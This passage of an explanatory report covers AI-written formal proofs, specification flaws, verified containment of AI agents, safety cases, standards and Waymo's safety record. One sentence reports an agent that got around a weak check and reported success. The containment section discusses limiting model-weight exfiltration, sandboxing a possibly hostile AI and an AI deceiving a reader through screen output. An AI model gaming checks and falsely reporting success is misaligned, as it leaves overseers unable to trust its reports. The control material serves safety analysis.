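VeriContest is a benchmark of about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust, each with a specification that experts have reviewed. When it came out in May 2026, the best model was GPT-5.5. Given the specification and the code, GPT-5.5 found a valid proof on its first attempt for 14% of the problems.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) translated the 1,007 problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 had proved them all. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. One function reverses the digits of a number, so that 472 becomes 274, and returns zero if the result is too large to store. The invariant Opus 5.5 found, much like the one for the radar readings, is that continuing from the current state always leads to the expected answer. The model wrote the proof, about 150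 lines, in two minutes.

The two results are not directly comparable, because Opus 5.5 could submit each proof up to 40 times and GPT-5.5 only once. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 with the benchmark's original verification tool on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. Opus 5.5 solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. It may have seen some of the published proofs in training, but nobody had written Lean proofs of these theorems before.

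Proofs about the designs of real systems are harder. *TLAPS-Bench* (November 2026) contains 70 theorems about 12 such designs. The best model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of them. The same model had proved all ten VeriContest theorems that Serbanuta and colleagues gave it, even at the lowest effort setting, so success on contest problems does not reliably predict success on larger systems. The choice of invariants and how the model divided them into parts greatly affected how much it then had to prove.

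AI systems also write long mathematical proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions that three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three came with Lean code. This is consistent with Lean catching such errors, though three papers are too few to show that it does. The post recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, but says nobody has yet run them systematically on this collection. A checked proof establishes a paper's theorem only if the statement written in Lean matches it.

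### Fleets of agents

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is betting that large numbers of AI agents can produce verified software, and eventually verified processors and firmware, on a scale that people never could. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann argues that this needs new infrastructure because today's proof tools were designed for human users. One idea is a shared database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, so that agents could build on one another's results without trusting one another. The programme is also developing ways for a small team to review specifications and assumptions, where undetected errors would be most likely to remain.

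ARIA's security projects have no results yet, but other groups have tested the same idea. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, produced a proof of 1.6 million lines, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. If both researchers worked full time, they spent about seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for the proof and tools of seL4.

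This comparison is rough. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on an existing logic and processor model. They also did much of the design themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. Their theorem doesn't rule out some important failures, such as xv6 ceasing to respond or leaking one program's data to another. But the proof covers several processor cores running at once, which the original seL4 proof did not.

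Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, on 123 widely used open-source libraries. The libraries already had test programs that fed them random inputs and checked for crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that no input causes a crash. The proofs cover 239 of these test programs and apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

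OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Never crashing is a modest property, since a library that never crashes can still always return the wrong answer. But Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows its published standard.

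These results show that proofs about programs of this size now take much less effort. The analysis from early 2026 gave 3 to 10 times as the most plausible speed-up over the next few years, and xv6 suggests about 35. The results do not show whether effort still grows with the square of the code's length, because xv6 is about as large as seL4 and the library proofs are separate. According to OpenNET, each compiled test program has about 18,000 instructions. If effort does still grow with the square of length, a 35-fold speed-up lets people verify programs only about six times as long for the same effort. None of these projects verified a processor, so the hardware part of ARIA's bet remains untested.

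### What remains in the trusted base

However cheap proofs become, each one still depends on things that nobody has proved. Together these form its trusted base. If any of them is wrong, the guarantee may fail even though the checker accepted every step. For the function that finds the smallest radar reading, they include:

| Trusted part | A failure that the proof would not reveal |
|---|---|
| Specification | It requires the smallest reading in the list, but the list may contain only old readings |
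| Axioms | Someone adds the false axiom that every list has at least one reading |
| Proof checker | A bug lets it accept an invalid step |
| Compiler and hardware | The compiler drops the last pass of the loop, so the car ignores one reading |
| Assumptions about users | A garage installs a radar that reports feet, and the software reads them as metres |

Axioms are statements that a checker accepts without proof. A false axiom can make every statement provable, so Serbanuta and colleagues accepted only proofs that rely on Lean's three standard axioms. They rewrote two of the programs because these used built-in lookup tables that would have added more axioms.

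The checker itself can have bugs. Lean's checker had faults, repaired in August 2026, that could have let false proofs through. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very good at finding such faults. This matters if the author of a proof might be hostile, because a hostile author could exploit a fault instead of reporting it. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and users can run a proof through all of them.

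Claude wrote one of the new checkers, under close expert supervision, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction. Lean's official checker confirmed this proof, so the two checkers are not fully independent, and the compiler could still introduce an error. The Lean team made another version in Rust because the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

Proofs about the compiled program, like those in the xv6 and library projects, remove the compiler from the trusted base. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, a common type of processor in PCs and servers. But these proofs still need a model of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model of their processor, and their theorem does not cover chips that reorder memory operations in ways the model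 excludes.

CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, is an older example of where errors tend to remain. In 2011 researchers tested it and other compilers with huge numbers of random programs. According to Fisher and colleagues, the researchers found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end and in its model of the hardware. They found none in its verified middle part, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding part.

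Users can also do things that a guarantee doesn't cover. The xv6 theorem describes what appears on the screen after certain commands. If the user enters a command that overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem's guarantees about the kernel still hold, but it no longer predicts the output.

### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specification that doesn't capture the intended task. The task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A function that always returns zero can therefore be validly proved to meet the specification, even though it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

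Our radar function could fail in the same way. If the specification required only that the result be one of the readings, a function that returns the largest reading would pass, and the car could brake too late.

Serious projects can have this problem too. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. This property is essential, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also has it, so the proof does not show that lean-zip makes files smaller.

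In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software, and a verifier proved 49,280 conditions about it. One encoder still worked for only one of the settings it was meant to support. Its proof was correct, but the specification left out the relevant property. Finding such defects required tests with known answers, trials with other software, and people who read the specifications. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

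Vempaty and colleagues measured how often AI-written specifications fall short. They first repeated an earlier method for producing verified Python programs, this time with Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for a standard set of short tasks, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had a specification for their result. For the rest, the verifier had mostly shown that the program terminates and has no internal errors. They emphasise a lower figure, 1.9%, which counts only programs whose specification refers to a separately defined requirement. That figure understates the share of useful specifications, because a good requirement does not need a separate definition.

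Their other, more informative measurement is of their own system, which requires every program to have such a specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools were right, the specifications of these programs were wrong or too weak. The true share of verified programs with bad specifications may be higher, since tests miss some errors.

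These figures are for Opus 4.7, and newer models probably do better, but there is less evidence about how well models write specifications than about how well they write proofs. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote an adequate specification from the problem description 48% of the time. Opus 5.5 got its perfect score starting from specifications that experts had already reviewed. Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how well their results carry over to commercial code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch. People also make mistakes in specifications. The analysis from early 2026 cites a study that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an Amazon encryption library.

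### Verified software around AI systems

Most of these projects concern ordinary software, but the same methods could help contain AI systems. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research what would do most to secure AI. Formal verification ranked ninth in importance and was not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The argument for it is that AI agents will soon be too numerous and too fast for people to watch, and that some may look for security holes in the computers they run on. A proof rules out a whole class of holes at once, and AI can now do much of the proof writing.

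The agenda, published in July 2026, proposes several projects:

- network equipment that provably limits how much data an AI agent can send out;
- a verified hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, for the computers in a data centre;
- programming environments in which agents can affect one another's work only through specified interfaces;
- logs that provably record every relevant action and that no agent can alter.

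A limit on outgoing data could make it much harder to steal a model. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the network lets out at most 100 megabytes a day, copying them out would take 1,400 days, or almost four years. A proof of this limit would have to cover every route out of the data centre. The limit would do little to protect small secrets such as passwords, which take only a few bytes.

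The HACMS test with the Linux partition is the closest precedent for containing an AI, because the attackers could run any code they liked inside the partition, as a hostile AI might. The xv6 kernel also has a sandbox for unverified programs, and a theorem guarantees that these programs cannot damage the kernel or change files they were not given access to. But they can still print anything on the screen, which might be enough for an AI system to deceive the person reading it. Containing an AI also requires a proof that it cannot read other programs' secrets. The xv6 kernel has no such proof, but seL4 has a form of one.

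The agenda contains proposals rather than results. Companies that advocate this work may also profit from it. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a start-up that makes oversight tools for AI agents. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, argues for AI-written proofs in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* and announces plans to apply them to critical AI infrastructure.

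A theorem about a sandbox, like the proof about our car's monitor, holds whatever the model inside has learned. Because it holds for good and bad models alike, it provides no evidence about which kind is inside.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest medication doses. Verified software ensures that the model can read only the current patient's record, write only to the suggestion field, and cannot bypass logging. The model could still suggest ten times the right dose without violating any of these properties. A verified limit on the dose would stop that error, but it would not ensure that a dose within the limit is right for the patient.

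## Auditing a guarantee before and after deployment

Suppose a supplier offers our car's maker an emergency-braking monitor and calls it "formally verified". That could mean a proof about motion on the road, a proof about a few dozen lines of code, or a proof about last year's version. The buyer can find out with five questions, in this order:

1. What exactly did the supplier prove?
2. Which version of which component does the proof cover?
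3. What does the proof assume?
4. What evidence supports each assumption?
5. What happens if an assumption is false?

### The questions applied to the car

The answer to the first question should be a formula. For our car there are two theorems. The first is that a car that obeys the braking rule keeps a gap of at least 2 metres. The second is that the monitor's code commands braking whenever the radar reading is below the threshold, which is 44.4 metres when both cars travel at 20 m/s. Neither theorem covers pedestrians or being hit from behind. The buyer should also check whether the second theorem establishes what the first one assumes. Here it establishes only that the code commands braking, while the first assumes that the car brakes, so the combined guarantee depends on the brakes working.

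Suppose the code proof covers version 3.1 of the monitor but neither of the neural networks. Leaving out the networks is acceptable because the monitor overrides them. But if the cars on the road run version 3.2, the supplier has not yet proved anything about the software in those cars.

The remaining links rest on quite different support:

| Link in the argument | Rests on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
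| The braking rule keeps the gap at 2 metres or more | Proof | The theorem prover has a bug |
| The monitor's code applies the rule to every reading | Proof | Something in the trusted base is wrong |
| The radar is within 2 metres of the true gap | Measurement, and a judgement that the tests resemble real use | Heavy rain |
| Our car brakes at 4 m/s² or more within half a second | Measurement | Worn tyres or ice |
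| The car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Judgement, informed by measurement | A sports car, or a collision further ahead |
| A 2-metre limit is the right requirement | Judgement | People care about harms it leaves out |

To answer the last question, the buyer can calculate what would happen if each assumption failed. Suppose the true gap is 42.4 metres, the smallest at which the learned controller may still be driving, and the car in front brakes as hard as it can. If its maximum braking is 9 m/s² instead of 8, our car hits it at about 2.5 m/s. If our own brakes manage only 3 m/s² instead of 4, our car hits it at 9.9 m/s, or 36 km/h. An error of 1 m/s² is far more dangerous in the assumption about our own brakes, so the buyer should ask for the brake and tyre tests first.

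### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "our car can follow other cars on dry motorways with acceptable risk", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which also records the context and assumptions of each claim.

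Farrell and colleagues describe several projects, including an underwater vehicle that follows pipes, whose engineers wrote an argument in this notation. They also used bowtie diagrams, which show a hazard's causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the barriers between them. The network proofs covered only part of the argument, which also had to address faults and the battery.

A proof supports one branch of the tree and changes what engineers have to measure in the others. Suppose tests show that, in every 10 million hours of driving, the radar assumption fails at most twice, the brake assumption at most once and the assumption about the car in front at most five times. If the proof is correct, the gap can fall below 2 metres only when at least one assumption fails, so this happens at most eight times in that period. To lower this bound, engineers need better evidence about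 the radar, brakes and traffic, or a design that tolerates larger errors.

The total also leaves out any hazard that nobody listed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the product, so it helps to have reviewers whose job is to find the argument's faults.

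### Aviation standards

Aviation regulators already accept proofs about ordinary software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main software standard, DO-178C, lets formal analysis replace some tests. But under DO-178C, engineers are expected to trace code back to requirements, and no requirement corresponds to an individual weight in a trained network. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* analyzes such gaps in preparation for a new standard.

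That standard is still unfinished. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

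The regulator's own rules are also incomplete. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but it is not legally binding. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026 the agency was still moving towards such requirements, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

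In 2023 EASA published a study with Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, on using formal methods to check a network that predicts when a part will wear out. It also managed a two-year research project to find concrete ways for applicants to show that they had trained a network properly. But until the standard and the rules are final, a company with a proof about a network has to agree with the regulator, case by case, on what the proof will be accepted as evidence of.

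### Road-vehicle standards

The standards for cars are more developed but less strict. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a program that crashes. It recommends but does not require formal verification of software units at the two highest of its four risk levels. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but misjudges distance in fog.

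Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, write that automotive systems must comply with ISO 21448. ISO standards, however, bind a manufacturer only where a law or contract refers to them. Yusuf and Gaaloul also warn that methods that work for conventional controllers often miss faults in learned ones, and use car following as their example.

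ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument, much like a safety case. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is also built around a safety case. A manufacturer could use a proof as evidence under either document, but neither requires one for a neural network.

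### Connecting a proof to the car on the road

A buyer who did not run the verification needs to know that the verified software is the software now in the car. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can establish this because changing even one weight changes the hash. The verification report includes the hash of the files it covers. When the car starts, a security chip computes the hash of the installed software and signs it with a key that only the chip holds. Anyone with the report can compare the two hashes.

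The hash has to cover everything the proof depends on. If it covers only the weights, a garage could change the constants that convert metres into network inputs, and the hashes would still match. It also has to cover the arithmetic library, because libraries can round differently. A hash can't detect a bent radar bracket, so the buyer still needs a physical inspection.

Matching hashes show that the report covers the same file that is installed in the car, but not that the report is true. If the supplier provides a formal proof, the buyer can run it through a proof checker. Otherwise, the buyer can rerun the verifier, which may take only seconds for a small controller, and preferably run a second tool as well. Both checks require access to the network, which suppliers often want to keep secret, so the usual compromise is an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement.

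A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that trust, because it shows that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing the calculation's inputs. In 2024 Chhavi Yadav and colleagues used this technique to prove fairness properties of secret networks, but the networks were very small.

### What retraining does to a proof

A proof about a network's weights applies only to those weights. The small handwritten controller from the beginning multiplies part of its input by 0.3, so it brakes at 3 m/s² or harder at every gap between 20 and 30 metres. If retraining changes the 0.3 to 0.29, the car brakes at only 2.9 m/s² at 30 metres and the property no longer holds, though the difference is too small for an ordinary test drive to reveal.

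A margin makes it easier to keep a proof valid when the weights change. If the rest of the argument needs only 2.5 m/s², this weight can take any value of 0.25 or more, provided the other weights stay the same. Engineers can prove this once for the whole range and then accept any update within it. With millions of weights, however, a verifier that lets all of them vary gets very loose bounds, so the permitted range would be tiny.

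A verifier can also reuse work from the old proof. Branch and bound spends much of its time finding which cases to split. In 2023 Shubham Ugare and colleagues presented IVAN, a verifier that saves the useful splits and starts from them when the network changes. It was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again on image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu networks. IVAN produces a complete new proof that doesn't depend on the old one still being valid. But the experiments used small changes, such as storing the weights with fewer bits. Training on new data can change a network much more, and the old splits may be of little use.

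Contracts limit how many proofs have to be redone when a component is retrained. In the earlier example, the controller had to stay within 0.5 metres of the ideal correction. If the retrained controller stays within that limit, the proofs about the camera, the brakes and the loop still hold. If its error is larger, the invariant widens, as it did with the less accurate camera, and the proof about the controller has to cover larger deviations.

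Retraining does not affect the proofs about the car's monitor or an agent's sandbox. But a developer who fine-tunes a language model has to recompute any limit on the probability of a bad reply, even for the same prompt.

### Watching the assumptions in service

Assumptions can also become false while the software stays the same, as tyres wear and traffic changes. The car can check some of these assumptions as it drives. Whenever it brakes hard, it can compare its actual deceleration with the assumed 4 m/s². It can also record each time a car in front brakes harder than 8 m/s² or the radar and camera disagree by more than their error limits allow.

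These records can reveal a problem before anyone crashes. Suppose the safety case assumes that cars in front brake harder than 8 m/s² at most once per 100,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day should record, on average, at most one such event every ten days. If it records three on the first day, the assumption is probably wrong, even though all the cars may have stopped in time. At the assumed rate, the chance of at least three independent events in a day is only about 1 in 6,500. If all three happened in one pile-up, the evidence is much weaker because the events aren't independent.

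A record is useful only if someone has decided in advance how to respond to it. The maker might raise the threshold on every car, lower the top speed, or stop using the system in rain. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include both validation before deployment and runtime assurance among ten principles for managing AI agents.

Farrell and colleagues also describe a robot arm that catches space debris. Its monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced, and the trials showed that the physical hardware could not meet some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

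### What Waymo's record shows

The alternative to a proof is a long driving record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries (about three, compared with 58 expected at the human rate).

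Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, matched human crash rates to the vehicle types, road types and places where Waymo drives. An independent study also found that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles. The two studies measured crashes differently, so their percentages are unlikely to match.

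No existing proof could have shown this. The record covers the whole system on real roads, and nobody had to model the weather, pedestrians or drunk drivers. A proof that the car never hits the one in front would not cover most of the crashes Waymo avoided, such as those at junctions.

The record is less informative about car following. Waymo's cars were involved in 88 injury crashes in which the front of one vehicle hit the back of another, only 48% fewer than the expected 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, even those in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo. It therefore doesn't show how often Waymo's cars fail to stop in time, which a proof of the 2-metre rule would address.

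The record also combines many versions of the software, so it does not establish how safe the newest one is. Waymo says that it uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and checks that process afterwards against the crash data. The cars have driven too few miles to support a conclusion about deaths alone. If they averaged 20 miles an hour, they drove for about 13.6 million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a target of one fatal accident per billion hours. To support a claim that they meet it, the cars would need to drive about 220 times as many hours without a fatal accident.

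Finally, the analysis covers only surface streets. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and another incident the next day involved highway patrol cars. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes a video of a Waymo trying to get past patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo paused freeway driving elsewhere too. Similar incidents had occurred in May. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department said the pattern had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps.

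The construction-zone incidents do not invalidate the crash statistics, which covered other roads. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so even a perfect count of freeway crashes would not have included them. Regulators had to look instead at how often the cars enter places where people are working.

A proof of the 2-metre rule would not have helped either, because a car can keep that gap while driving into a closed lane. The specification would have needed a rule such as "never enter a closed lane". With an up-to-date list of closures, engineers could prove that the route planner obeys this rule, but the proof would assume that the list is complete. Without such a list, the car has to recognise a closure from cones, signs and parked lorries, and nobody has a formula for what counts as a closure, just as nobody has one for a pedestrian. A safety case could have included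 the claim that the cars recognise closures, with supporting evidence. The incidents in May would then have counted against that claim, and those in November against the claim that the corrections had worked.

The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 independent encounters with closures without a failure. It could collect them in simulation or on test tracks, but someone would have to judge whether those closures resemble the ones on real freeways.
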